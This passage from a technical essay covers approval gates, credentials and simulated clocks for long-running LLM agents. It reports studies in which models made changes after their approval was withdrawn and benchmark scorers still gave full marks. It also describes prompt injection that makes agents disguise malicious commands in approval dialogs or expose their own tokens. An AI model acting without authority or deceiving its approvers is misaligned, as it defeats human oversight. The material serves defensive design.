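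Rewriting the user's request, the first of three remedies, reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected just 14% of the vulnerable sequences in the agent's own plans. Combining two calls into one operation worked better, cutting the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. With all three remedies, the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

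The 29-hour gap in the delivery-address task is about 60,000 times as long as 1.7 seconds, and the steps before and after it can't be combined because a person has to make a decision in between. Suppose four things go wrong during the wait. On Tuesday afternoon, the agent edits the migration file so that it also deletes an old column. That evening, another team adds a table with the same name as the agent's. On Wednesday at noon, the company freezes all database changes before a sale. At 15:00, a webhook delivers the engineer's approval twice.

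| Remedy | What it catches here | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tie the approval to the exact action | The edited migration file | The other team's table and the freeze |
| Let the approval expire | An approval that sits unused for too long | Changes before the engineer answered |
| Check the conditions again before acting | The other team's table and the freeze | Any condition that nobody listed |
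| Allow only one use | The second delivery, which made LangGraph act twice in Khan's tests | A first use that is already out of date |

Setting an expiry time on an approval can give false reassurance, because the request may already be out of date when the engineer approves it. An approval that lasts an hour is still valid at 15:10 on Wednesday, even though it is based on a description from the previous morning. The request itself should expire, or the harness should update the description when the engineer opens it.

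The approval also has to record what the engineer agreed to. Slides from a UT Austin course use the example of an agent that publishes a makeup quiz. The approval lists the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times. It also includes a hash of the questions (a short code that changes if the questions do) and two preconditions, that nobody has attempted the quiz and that it is not yet published. An approval for the migration would list the database and a hash of the migration file, with the preconditions that the database structure is at the expected version and that no freeze is in effect.

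### The same request with a different effect

An approved action's effect can change even if its wording stays the same. An agent might get permission in the morning to email the "customers" list, and by the afternoon the list may have another 3,000 addresses. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent. The researchers collected 1,377 actions that models proposed in four controlled settings. When people's approvals covered only a tool, a session or an action's arguments, 7.8% of the actions had a broader effect than the approval allowed.

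The proposed remedy, EffectGuard, first does a dry run, which works out the action's effect without carrying the action out. The person approves that effect, and EffectGuard checks just before the real action that the effect has not grown. It let no unsafe effects through and blocked no harmless ones. Refusing to act after any change was equally safe but blocked some harmless actions.

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) tested the first and third remedies in the table separately and together. A program changed the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions after approval, which made 4,403 of them invalid. A system that checked only at the time of approval carried out all 4,403. Tying approvals to the exact action reduced the share carried out to 60.5%, and tying them to the surrounding state reduced it to 39.0%. Doing both stopped every invalid action,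 and none of the methods blocked a valid one.

The 60.5% and 39.0% depend on the mix of changes in the test, so they don't show which remedy matters more in practice. The combined method also did worse on a test suite written by other researchers, where 25% of 2,560 attacks still succeeded. The method could check only the conditions it was designed to track.

A program has to find a single approval that meets all the conditions, because if it checks each condition separately, different approvals can satisfy different checks. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives an example that carries over to the migration. Suppose one engineer approves the migration for version 7 of the database structure. The structure moves to version 8, and a second engineer approves the migration for version 8 but then withdraws that approval. If the program checks whether any approval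 is still in force, it finds the first engineer's. If it then checks whether any approval names the current version, it finds the second engineer's. Both checks pass, although no engineer currently approves running the migration on version 8.

The check and the write must also happen as one indivisible operation, or the approval could become invalid between them. This is harder when approvals and data belong to different services. Santos-Grueiro proposes that the approval service issue a single-use reservation with an expiry time, which the database uses up as it makes the change. Someone who withdraws an approval once the reservation is issued may have to wait for the reservation to expire, so it should last only a short time.

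### What current products and models do

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories, all since fixed, from Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, an approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed. For example, if an OpenClaw user approved a command that ran a script, the command would still run after someone rewrote the script. In the other 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. Two widely used frameworks, LangChain and OpenHands, don't recheck approvals or outside conditions when they run an approved action.

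To see whether models would notice such changes themselves, Santos-Grueiro gave five of them 18 tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the conditions changed. The agents received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often they completed the task without authority:

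| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's service refused some runs as possible cybersecurity misuse. Without a signal, agents could have discovered only 14 of the 36 changes with their ordinary tools, so those results make them look worse than they are. The status tool is a fairer test. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the change in 34 runs, and Sonnet in only 12. A notice helped every model, but Qwen failed in some runs because it sent the write before a notice could arrive. The service that carries out the write should therefore do its own check.

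Benchmarks can miss agents that act after permission is withdrawn. On three customer-service tasks, Santos-Grueiro withdrew permission just before the agent's first change. Four of the models made the change anyway in every run, and the benchmark's scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

### What you approve is what executes

All of these remedies assume that the approver saw the real action. In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the description in the approval dialog. An attacker who takes control of the agent, for instance through prompt injection, can make it describe a harmless change to editor settings while it prepares to download and run malicious code.

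Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, borrows a principle from digital signatures, where the document on the screen must match the one the person signs. Weng's version, consent integrity, has four conditions:

1. A trusted program, not the agent, describes the action to the person.
2. The description includes everything relevant to security, such as deleted data or contact with an outside server.
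3. The agent can't alter the description or answer on the person's behalf.
4. The action that runs is exactly the one the person approved.

No program can fully analyze every command, so Weng relaxes the second condition. If the program can't determine what a command does, it must label the command uninspectable and ask the person.

Weng's prototype decodes disguised commands and reads the scripts they run. It also checks a hash of the approved action against the action about to run, and in a small test it refused all three actions that had been swapped after approval. It flagged 90.0% of 1,330 commands from a public catalogue of ways to misuse ordinary Unix programs. It let the other 10.0% through without a warning because each used a program on its trusted list. A shorter list would let fewer through but flag more everyday commands, and the prototype already labelled 87.0% of the 28,798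 everyday commands tested as uninspectable. People who see that many approval requests may stop reading them.

The prototype assumes, rather than ensures, that agents can't bypass it or tamper with the approval screen, and Weng did not test it with commercial agents. Consent integrity would also solve only part of the late migration problem. If the file hasn't changed between Tuesday and Wednesday, the hash still matches, even if the other team has changed the database.

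An approval request can describe a command accurately and still leave out why it matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends showing the person's original restriction word for word, the exact action, and the combined effect of that action and earlier steps. The approver should also be able to inspect the evidence and see where it is missing. These details are especially useful after a long wait, when the approver may have forgotten the restriction.

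### When nobody answers

If a request goes unanswered, the agent can keep waiting, proceed after a deadline, or escalate by asking someone else. Let *p* be the probability that the person would have said no, *L* the loss if the agent proceeds wrongly, and *D* the cost of waiting longer. Looking only at expected costs, the agent should proceed if

pL < D

Suppose there is a 30% chance that Monday's assumption is wrong, and redoing the code would cost $10. The expected loss is $3, probably less than the cost of a lost night, so proceeding makes sense. For the migration, suppose there is a 2% chance that the engineer would object, but a mistake would cost $50,000. The expected loss is $1,000, and delaying a convenience feature by a day is unlikely to cost that much, so it makes sense to wait.

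An agent should not make this calculation for its own approvals. A company requires approval because it wants a person to judge *p* and *L*, and an agent that proceeds on its own estimate removes that safeguard. Silence may also be a bad sign, because an engineer who suspects a problem might spend a day looking into it, while one who sees no problem might approve within a minute.

An agent can therefore justify proceeding when a question goes unanswered past a deadline, if it can easily undo its work. When it needs approval, it should proceed after a deadline only if the owner set that deadline in advance for particular low-risk actions. The system in *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) works roughly this way, pausing until someone explicitly approves unless its operator has configured automatic approval. Deadlines should count only working hours, or a request sent on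 Friday evening could be approved automatically on Saturday.

Escalation makes sense when a delay would cause serious problems and the second person has both the authority and the knowledge to decide. If the agent had asked another database engineer at 14:00 on Tuesday, the task might have ended that afternoon, about a day earlier. When the agent escalates, the harness should withdraw the first request so that two answers can't arrive. It should also tell the second person about any earlier refusal, or the agent could keep asking until someone agrees.

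In all other cases, stopping is the best default, although people forget about stopped tasks. The agent should leave a note of what it needs and from whom, and release any locks it holds.

### How long pull requests wait

The most detailed figures on waiting come from pull requests. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in public repositories with more than 100 stars. Of those that people or bots merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours.

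Only 39.7% of all the pull requests drew a review or comment from any account other than the author's, so the six-minute merges are not evidence of fast reviewers. Many developers who start agents can merge the results themselves, and may have read the code before the pull request existed. In a comparison within the same repositories, 9.6% of agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, versus 2.9% of people's.

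*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) also found that agents' pull requests had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month it covered. In projects that merge some pull requests without review, the share of agents' pull requests merged that way ranged from 69% for tests to 25% for bug fixes. This suggests that maintainers focus their reviews on riskier changes.

Waiting times depend heavily on the project. Russo estimates that, for waits of several hours, agents' pull requests typically take about 2.8 times as long in a slow repository (one standard deviation from the mean) as in an average one. The factor is about 2.2 for people's pull requests. An agent that expects a reply should therefore base its deadline on the project's history.

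*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 11,048 closed pull requests in repositories with at least 500 stars. Maintainers had merged 61% and rejected 39%. These figures exclude pull requests that were still open. In Russo's sample of more active repositories, about 4.5% were open when the data ended, but some of those were new rather than abandoned.

These figures measure the wait for a reviewer only roughly. Copilot, for instance, opens its draft pull request when it begins work. *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of a fintech startup, warns that the time from opening to first approval therefore includes the time Copilot spends writing the code. Russo's waiting times also exclude pull requests that were still open, which removes the longest waits. Waits for code review are a poor guide to how long a database engineer takes to approve a migration.

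There is less evidence on what agents do with the replies. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 40,214 pull requests and found that who submitted them mattered most for whether they were merged. Features of the review had contrasting effects for agents and people, so habits that work with human contributors may not work with agents.

In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, a clear refusal was often not enough to get the task finished. In 42 runs per model, the service was set to refuse the outdated action, but an authorised way forward remained, such as renewing a condition. GPT-5.6 Sol found it in 30 runs, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

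### Credentials that last the whole run

Asking about every action would make long runs impractical, so owners also give agents standing permissions. These include rules such as "always allow this command" and credentials such as access tokens, which let whoever holds them use a service. A standing rule must be as precise as a single approval. In one of the OpenClaw advisories, a user had added a command to the allowlist, and OpenClaw also ran it with different arguments.

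If the delivery-address agent had one token for the whole task, the token would stay valid for 46 hours, although the agent was active for only 100 minutes. Someone who copied the token on Monday evening could use it all night while the agent was switched off.

In the first version of Managed Agents, credentials were in the same container as the code Claude wrote. According to Anthropic, an attacker using prompt injection only had to convince Claude to read its own environment. With the tokens, the attacker could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. Anthropic considered limiting what each token could do, but this relies on a guess about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and the guess becomes less reliable as Claude improves.

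Anthropic instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. When the system sets up the sandbox, it uses an access token to copy the code repository and connects it so that Claude can send and fetch changes without handling the token. Tokens for MCP tools are in a secure vault. Claude sends its request to a proxy, which identifies the session, fetches the right credential and calls the outside service without exposing the credential to Claude or the harness.

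This arrangement suits tasks with long pauses. A checkpoint or snapshot stolen during the 29-hour wait need not contain a working password, and the owner can replace an expired token in the vault without changing the paused run. But the proxy protects only the credential. If an attacker persuades the agent to request a harmful action that the credential permits, the proxy will carry it out unless something also checks whether anyone has approved it.

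## How simulated clocks skip the waiting

A 29-hour wait for approval of a database migration is tolerable for a company, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to train a model on such tasks. Reinforcement learning proceeds in rounds of attempts, and the model changes slightly after each round. Suppose training takes 100 rounds, run one after another. At 46 hours 10 minutes per round, the delivery-address task would occupy the training environment for 192 days, and the agent would be working for only seven of them. Extra machines would allow more attempts per round but would not make any round shorter.

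A simulated clock can remove most of the other 185 days. The environment controls this clock and the agent treats it as the real time, so the clock can advance 29 hours within a second. Deciding when it may skip ahead is hard because the agent still does its work in real time.

### Discrete-event simulation

A discrete-event simulation models the world as a series of events, each at a particular instant, with nothing changing between them. The program keeps a list of scheduled events. It takes the earliest, sets the clock to that event's time, carries out the event, adds any new events that follow from it, and repeats. A simulation can instead advance the clock in small, equal steps, but with one-second steps, a 29-hour wait would take 104,400 steps in which nothing happens. A discrete-event simulation covers the same wait in one step.

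This works well when the simulation determines how long everything takes. But a language-model agent runs real programs on a real computer, and nobody knows in advance when it will finish. Suppose the agent starts a 20-minute test run at 17:10 on Monday, and the next scheduled event is at 09:10 on Tuesday. If the clock jumped straight to that event, the tests would appear to have taken 16 hours, and a time limit might have stopped them.

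### Dates written into prompts

The simplest way to simulate the passing of time is to tell the model what day it is. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presented a system for agents that learn from their mistakes, along with a benchmark to test it. The first part of the benchmark covers 30 simulated workdays, with 346 questions and file-editing tasks. According to *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026), which later adapted the benchmark, the original version represented the passing of time only by writing dates into the prompts.

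This method needs no special software and skips every night and weekend. But only the prompt contains the simulated date. If the agent checks the system clock or a file's modification time, it gets the real date. That matters in MetaClaw, where some tasks require file names that begin with the date. A memory system that stamps its notes with the computer's time would also file a simulated month of notes under one or two days.

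Nothing can happen on such a timeline while the agent works, either. A reply can't arrive halfway through a task, and a job the agent scheduled for 02:00 won't start when the prompt jumps to the next morning.

### Charging a fixed time for each action

Some simulations move the clock forward by a set amount whenever the agent acts. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a job in a simulated organisation for one workday. Each call to the model advances the clock by 30 seconds, whichever model it is and however long the call really takes. At that rate, the delivery-address agent's 100 minutes of work would equal 200 calls.

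In two business simulations, each action takes more simulated time so that a run can cover a longer period. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), checking a balance takes 10 minutes of a 600-minute working day, and opening a store takes 60. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), each business command takes 30 minutes, so an agent can issue at most 20 a day. In both, an agent with nothing left to do can skip to the next morning. *CoffeeBench* also wakes an idle agent during the day if an offer or message arrives.

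Advancing the simulated clock by fixed amounts makes comparisons between models fairer, because a slow server can't make an agent miss a deadline. It also hides real differences in duration. CoworkerBench adds the same 30 seconds whether the model replies at once or reasons for five minutes, so it can't test whether an agent thinks too long before acting.

### ARE: skipping when the agent chooses to wait

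Meta Superintelligence Labs introduced a more realistic clock in *ARE* (Agents Research Environments, 2025). *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) is a newer account of the platform and its main benchmark, Gaia2 (also written GAIA-2). The benchmark places an agent in a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, chat and a calendar.

In ARE, an event is any action by the agent or any change in an app. The platform queues events by time, runs each one when it is due and logs it. An event can be scheduled for a fixed time, such as noon on Wednesday, or relative to another event, such as one minute after the agent's message.

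A dependency graph determines which events must happen before others. In the delivery-address task, the developer's answer would depend on the agent's question, so it could not arrive before the question. An event with several predecessors happens only after all of them have happened. Other events check conditions. One might cancel a taxi only if the agent has booked one, and another might end the run as a failure if the agent has not made a booking within 30 seconds of the request.

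The agent learns about events through notifications, which the harness adds to its context before each step. Researchers can choose among three levels:

| Level | What the agent gets notified about |
|---|---|
| Low | Messages from the user only |
| Medium (the default in Gaia2) | Also new emails and chats, and changes to orders, taxis and the calendar |
| High | All events, including new products in a shop |

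An agent can still find other changes by looking for them. In one scenario, a user has the agent ask their mother for the family's streaming password and then forward it to their father. While the agent is searching the chat app for her reply, a notification shows that she answered by email. The agent stops searching, opens the email and forwards the password.

While the agent works on a turn, ARE's clock normally follows real time, so a minute of model reasoning takes a minute of simulated time. The clock speeds up only when the agent calls a tool to wait, either for a set period or until the next notification. ARE then moves from event to event, like a discrete-event simulation, and returns to real time when the wait is over. Between turns, ARE pauses the simulation until the next message.

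When a simulation runs in real time, faults such as an outage at the company hosting the model could also make the agent miss a deadline. Froger and colleagues therefore pause the simulation during each response and then move the clock forward by a matching amount.

The time saved depends on whether the agent calls the waiting tool. If it did so at 17:40 on Monday, it could have its answer almost immediately. If it kept reloading its inbox instead, the clock would stay at normal speed and the overnight wait would take 15 and a half real hours. Meta avoided the problem in Gaia2's Time scenarios, which test whether an agent acts at the right moment, by limiting them to about five minutes.

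Jung and colleagues point out that ARE also lets only the scenario schedule events. If the agent has its own nightly job for tidying its memory, ARE cannot put that job on the timeline.

### SCLATE: skipping when nothing is busy

SCLATE, which Jung and colleagues developed at Apple, skips waiting time without the agent having to ask. Its clock follows real time while the agent is working or a background job is running. Once both have finished, the clock jumps to the next scheduled event.

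Programmers already use this rule to test ordinary software. According to Temporal's *Testing*, the company's test server fast-forwards through timers except while activities are running. A program that sleeps for a day can therefore finish its test in seconds.

In SCLATE, both the benchmark and the agent can add events. The benchmark adds new tasks, incoming messages, changes to the world and grading. The agent's side adds its own scheduled jobs, memory tidying, and the starts and ends of sessions. In plain language, the scheduling loop is:

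```text
while events may still come, or something is busy:
    record the current time, world, agent actions and grades
    collect the next event from each source that has one ready

    if the agent or a background job is busy:
        advance the clock by the real time that has passed
        if any events are due, carry out the earliest

    otherwise:
        if there are no events left, stop
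        choose the earliest event
        move the clock to its time, or leave it if that time has passed
        carry out the event

    read what has changed in the world and what the agent did
```

The busy branch lets events reach an agent while it is working. In one Gaia2 run, three people deleted calendar entries and a taxi arrived, all within about a second. The first event started a new turn. The other three arrived while Claude Code was handling it, so they went into a queue, and the agent received them together about seven seconds later, when its first tool call returned. Across all Gaia2 runs with Claude Code, 36% of notifications arrived while the agent was working.

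The agent's programs must also use the simulated time. SCLATE uses libfaketime, a library that intercepts a program's requests for the time and returns the simulated time, so the harness, the agent's shell commands and its memory system all have the same date. For example, on the 23rd simulated workday of two MetaClaw runs, Claude Code and another harness, Hermes, each gave the model April 15, 2026 as the date.

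libfaketime does not reach every program. Debian's manual warns that it fails with statically linked programs, which contain their own copies of library code, and with programs set to run with administrator rights whoever starts them. Jung and colleagues claim only that it worked for the harnesses and memory systems they tested.

SCLATE can also stop the agent before a long gap and restart it afterwards. It saves the agent's files and memory when a session ends and can restore them for the next one. The new process has to work from what the agent saved, much as the delivery-address agent would on Wednesday.

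### The delivery-address task on SCLATE's clock

Here is how SCLATE's loop would handle the task from Monday to Wednesday:

| Clock at start | What happens | Clock at end | Real time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 17:00 | The scheduler delivers the issue. The agent works, then asks its question | Mon 17:40 | 40 min |
| Mon 17:40 | Nothing is busy, so the clock jumps to the developer's answer | Tue 09:10 | About 1 s |
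| Tue 09:10 | The agent finishes the code and requests approval | Tue 10:00 | 50 min |
| Tue 10:00 | Nothing is busy, so the clock jumps to the engineer's approval | Wed 15:00 | About 1 s |
| Wed 15:00 | The agent runs the migration and closes the issue | Wed 15:10 | 10 min |

The scheduler sets the time of the developer's answer only when the agent asks the question, using the scenario's rule. If the rule is "15 and a half hours later", an agent that works twice as fast asks at 17:20 and gets its answer at 08:50 the next day, before the developer has arrived at work. The scenario's author would need a better rule, such as having the developer reply immediately if they are still at their desk and at 09:10 the next day otherwise.

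The author can also make the world change during a wait. Suppose that at 19:00 on Tuesday, another team adds a table with the same name as the agent's. The scheduler would jump nine hours, add the table, and jump another 20 hours to the approval. Without a notification, the agent would discover the change only by checking the database before it ran the migration.

A scheduled job would split a jump in the same way. Jung and colleagues traced a MetaClaw run in which Claude Code finished its last task of the day and the clock jumped 15.6 hours to 02:00. The agent's memory system then took one second to condense eight saved facts into three, and the clock jumped another eight hours to the morning.

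### How much time skipping can save

Skipping shortens the waiting but not the work. Let *E* be the elapsed time on the simulated clock, *A* the agent's active time, and *O* the overhead, meaning the extra real time for jumps, restarts and similar steps. If the clock skips all the waiting, then

speed-up = E / (A + O)

For the delivery-address task, *E* is 2,770 minutes and *A* is 100. With no overhead, the speed-up is 27.7, and ten minutes of overhead would reduce it to about 25. The run can't take less than 100 minutes, however fast the jumps are.

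| Task | Simulated time | Real time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery address | 46 h 10 min | At least 100 min | At most 27.7 |
| The same, if approval took a week | 185 h 10 min | At least 100 min | At most 111 |
| Six hours of programming without a pause | 6 h | At least 6 h | None |
| MetaClaw in SCLATE, median of 100 runs | 40 days | 5.9 h | 162 |
| One Gaia2 Time scenario in SCLATE | 334 s | 201 s | 1.7 |

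A higher speed-up doesn't necessarily mean better software. If the engineer takes a week to approve the migration, the speed-up quadruples, but the run still takes 100 minutes. MetaClaw's figure is so high because its 30 workdays span 40 calendar days, and most of that time is nights, weekends and idle hours. In the traced run, SCLATE's 70 jumps covered 39.5 simulated days in a total of 22 seconds, so almost all of the run's 11 real hours went into the working sessions.

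Gaia2's Time scenarios are so short that there is little waiting to remove. In the scenario in the table, the agent invites four people to a film night, and their replies arrive between 107 and 200 seconds after the agent reports back to the user. The clock jumped 102 seconds to the first reply and later made jumps of 15 and 18 seconds. Across the Time scenarios, the clock jumped in only about half the runs, and the largest speed-up was 4.3x.

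A faster model would therefore help a trainer much more than it would help the online shop. Doubling the agent's speed would finish the real task only five minutes sooner, but it would cut the simulated run from 100 minutes to 50, and the 100 training rounds from about seven days to about three and a half.

The agent can also lose the time saved if it waits for the engineer by running a command that sleeps for an hour. Under SCLATE's rule, the command counts as work, so it takes an hour of real time.

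### Checking that skipping doesn't change the results

A clock that skips time could deliver events late or in the wrong order, or change how the agent behaves. Jung and colleagues tested for this with 50 Gaia2 scenarios, half about timing and half about adapting to changes. They ran the same agent, Hermes with the model Claude Haiku 4.5, in three environments: Meta's original, SCLATE with jumps turned off, and SCLATE with jumps turned on. Each scenario ran seven times in each environment, or 1,050 runs in total.

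All three environments delivered every scheduled event in the same order. The median event arrived within 0.9 seconds of its scheduled time, and no event was more than 2.0 seconds off. The pass rates overlapped, and running a scenario once in SCLATE and once in the original gave different results about as often as running it twice in the same environment.

The comparison required several changes to Gaia2. Meta's version judges the agent at its first message to the user and ends the run if the judge rejects the turn. Its connection to Hermes also treated text from an interrupted turn as a message. As a result, every Time run failed, even if the agent later completed the task on schedule. Jung and colleagues removed the early stop, stopped counting interrupted text as a message, and graded each run as a whole after it ended. The pass rates in the comparison were therefore not measured under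 Gaia2's original rules.

In the larger evaluation, SCLATE delivered all 13,050 outside events that came due in 12,000 Gaia2 runs. The researchers could check the delay for 6,999 of these events, and 98.7% of those arrived with the delay the scenario specified.

These are good tests of the scheduler, at least over short periods. They are weaker evidence that an agent behaves the same after a simulated night as after a real one, because the Time scenarios last only a few minutes, the comparison used one model, and the original environment is itself a simulation. Nobody has compared 40 simulated days with 40 real ones, and doing so would require the long wait that SCLATE was built to avoid.

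### Outside services, people and unplanned changes

A simulated clock controls only the programs connected to it. Outside services still run on real time, which can teach an agent the wrong lesson. Stripe, for example, uses idempotency keys to prevent duplicate payments, and may delete a key after 24 hours. If an agent sent a charge to Stripe's live service and retried it 29 simulated hours later, only about a second would have passed in real time. The key would still prevent a duplicate payment, so the agent would learn that retrying after 29 hours is safe.

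Resuming to read Wednesday's approval would also seem far cheaper than it is, because the model provider's cache would probably still be valid after a simulated 29-hour wait but would have expired during a real one. A simulated clock can also cause failures that a real wait wouldn't. If a program's clock has jumped 40 days ahead, it may reject a website's valid security certificate as expired.

Developers can avoid such conflicts by simulating the services as well. Jung and colleagues ran Gaia2's app servers inside each container. But someone then has to simulate every service the agent needs, including details like Stripe's 24-hour limit.

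People are harder to simulate. In CoworkerBench, language models play 482 coworkers, who have their own goals and can refuse requests or put pressure on the agent. The models write every reply, but the coworkers act only when the agent does something that affects them or the script gives them a turn, and their turns take no simulated time. A real database engineer might read half of a request, go to a meeting, ask a colleague about the request, and withdraw an approval an hour after giving it. A scenario can include any of this, but only if its author thinks of it.

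Barres and colleagues limit their simulated coworkers because they want to measure the agent. They discard any run in which the scripted events did not happen as written, and they cite earlier work in which changing only the simulator changed agents' scores. This control makes runs comparable, but it also removes some of the unpredictability of working with people.

The simulated world around the task also changes only when the script changes it. During a real 29-hour wait, other developers might merge dozens of changes, a new version of a software library might come out, and a disk might fill up. Some Gaia2 scenarios include random tool failures and irrelevant messages, but its designers chose which kinds of disruption to include. The timing of events in different apps can also conflict. Froger and colleagues acknowledge that they don't ensure that the times of a person's messages match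 that person's calendar, so someone might chat throughout a meeting.

A developer could make the changes more realistic by replaying a recorded day from a real project. The recording would include surprises that no scenario author had planned, but the people in it could not react to anything the agent did.

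## What training and testing over simulated days has shown

A simulated month of agent work takes about six hours to run when the waiting is removed. Jung and colleagues used SCLATE to compare agents over simulated months, and then to train a small model on part of a simulated month.

### Why long runs are hard to learn from

GRPO, a widely used method of reinforcement learning, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the scores. If attempt *i* earns reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

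Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes the tokens in an above-average attempt more likely and those in a below-average attempt less likely. This takes many attempts. Jung and colleagues' one experiment with GRPO, on coding tasks, used 64 attempts in each of 73 rounds, or 4,672 in total. If each attempt had been a 30-workday MetaClaw run at the median 5.9 hours, the 73 rounds would have taken 18 days, with all 64 runs in each round going at once.

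Long runs also make it hard to tell which decisions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment. If an agent saves an excellent note on day 3 but the run as a whole scores below average, GRPO makes the note less likely, along with everything else in the run. One note's effect is also small compared with the variation between runs. Suppose an agent has an independent 50% chance of passing each of MetaClaw's 346 rounds. The number it passes then has a standard deviation of √(346 × 0.25), or about 9.3. A note that turns one later failure into a pass raises the total by 1. By this rough estimate, detecting that change at twice its standard error would take about 700 runs with the note and 700 without it.

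Scoring each round separately shortens the delay, but it doesn't help the agent learn to write useful notes. Thursday's session has only what the agent or its memory system saved on Monday. If Thursday's work succeeds because of Monday's note, a reward for Thursday's round reinforces Thursday's actions but not the writing of the note.

Within a single task, detailed checking helps. Gaia2 compares every action that changes something with a list of expected actions, including their order and timing. Froger and colleagues tested this checker on 450 hand-labelled runs, and it agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone. But people had to write the expected actions for each scenario in advance, which would be much harder for a month of open-ended work.

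### Ten models over 30 simulated workdays

MetaClaw has 346 rounds, of which 224 check a file the agent has produced and 122 are multiple-choice questions. Five office rules, covering things like timestamps, file names and backups, recur across the simulated days. An agent receives a correction when it gets a round wrong, so it should do better later if it remembers its corrections.

Jung and colleagues ran ten models through the whole month in ten configurations. They tested Claude Code without memory, with its built-in memory, and with one of three added systems (Mem0, Hindsight or GBrain) on top of the built-in one. They tested Hermes the same way but without GBrain, and OpenAI's Codex only with its built-in memory. The table shows the share of rounds passed by six of the models. "Best added" is the highest score among the added systems, so it slightly overstates how well they perform.

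| Model | Claude Code: none | Built-in | Best added | Hermes: none | Built-in | Best added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.2% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 43.6% | 59.8% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.6% | 60.4% | 74.0% | 45.4% | 64.2% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.5% | 50.3% | 56.4% | 41.0% | 53.8% | 68.8% |
| Gemini-3.7F | 63.9% | 79.2% | 81.8% | 73.4% | 77.8% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 49.7% | 69.7% | 74.3% | 52.9% | 71.4% | 68.2% |
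| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.0% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 59.3% | 74.0% | 74.6% |

For all ten models, every configuration with memory scored higher than the same harness without it. Adding a second memory system helped less reliably, scoring below the built-in memory alone in 11 of 50 comparisons, eight of them with Hermes. In seven of the 11, the gap was under four points and could easily be chance, because each combination ran only once. The largest drop was from 71.4% to 63.3%, when Mem0 was added to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on Hermes.

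The table is a poor ranking of the models themselves, because the Claude models ran at high reasoning effort and GPT-5.4 ran with no reasoning.

Gemini-3.7F scored high without memory because it searched transcripts of earlier sessions, using a tool that remained available when memory was turned off. These searches made up 7.6% of its tool calls, compared with at most 1.6% for any other model. An agent can therefore recover a rule from its records without a memory system if it searches them. The searching raised Gemini's token use, which had a median of 528 million for the month. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used 171 million, and its median accuracy was only about four points lower.

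The harness also affected the pass rate. Haiku passed 59.8% of rounds with Hermes's built-in memory and 46.0% with Claude Code's. Based on the transcripts, Jung and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's tools for managing saved skills and to a rule that makes the agent verify its work after tool calls.

Claude Code's built-in memory did better than Hermes's on a different test, LongMemEval. The researchers split the test's long conversation histories into sessions on consecutive simulated days, stopped the agent between sessions and asked about earlier facts at the end. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Claude Code scored 91 and Hermes 51. Hermes's memory has a small size limit and rejects new facts once it is full. Adding Hindsight, which has no such limit, raised Hermes's score to 74.

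### Tasks that change while the agent works

In MetaClaw, the next round waits until the agent has finished the current one. Gaia2 tests what happens when the world doesn't wait. Jung and colleagues ran all 800 of its core scenarios with five models in each of three harnesses, which gives 15 scores for each kind of task:

| Kind of task | Example | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
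| Search | Find the city where most of the user's friends live | 56.2% | 94.4% |
| Execution | Add a year to the age of every contact aged 24 or younger | 36.9% | 86.9% |
| Ambiguity | Ask for clarification when a request contradicts itself | 9.4% | 73.8% |
| Adaptability | Update the calendar if a friend suggests another time | 15.0% | 37.5% |
| Time | Order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes | 9.4% | 34.4% |

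The best Adaptability and Time scores were about half the best score in any other category. An agent that handles a request well may still do badly when part of it depends on a later event. With Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 passed 92.5% of the Search tasks but 28.1% of the Time tasks.

The same weakness appeared in the original results, where GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had the best overall score, 42%, but failed on time-sensitive tasks. Froger and colleagues expected that training models with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks would eventually close such gaps.

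Speed may be part of the problem, because Gaia2's clock runs while the model is thinking. Sonnet's Time score fell from 28.1% to 13.8% when it ran in Codex. Jung and colleagues caution that the scores partly depend on how quickly each harness and hosting service responds. The Time scenarios also last only minutes, so they test whether an agent notices a late reply, but not whether it remembers what to do with a reply that arrives two days later.

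### Training a small model on days 1 to 20

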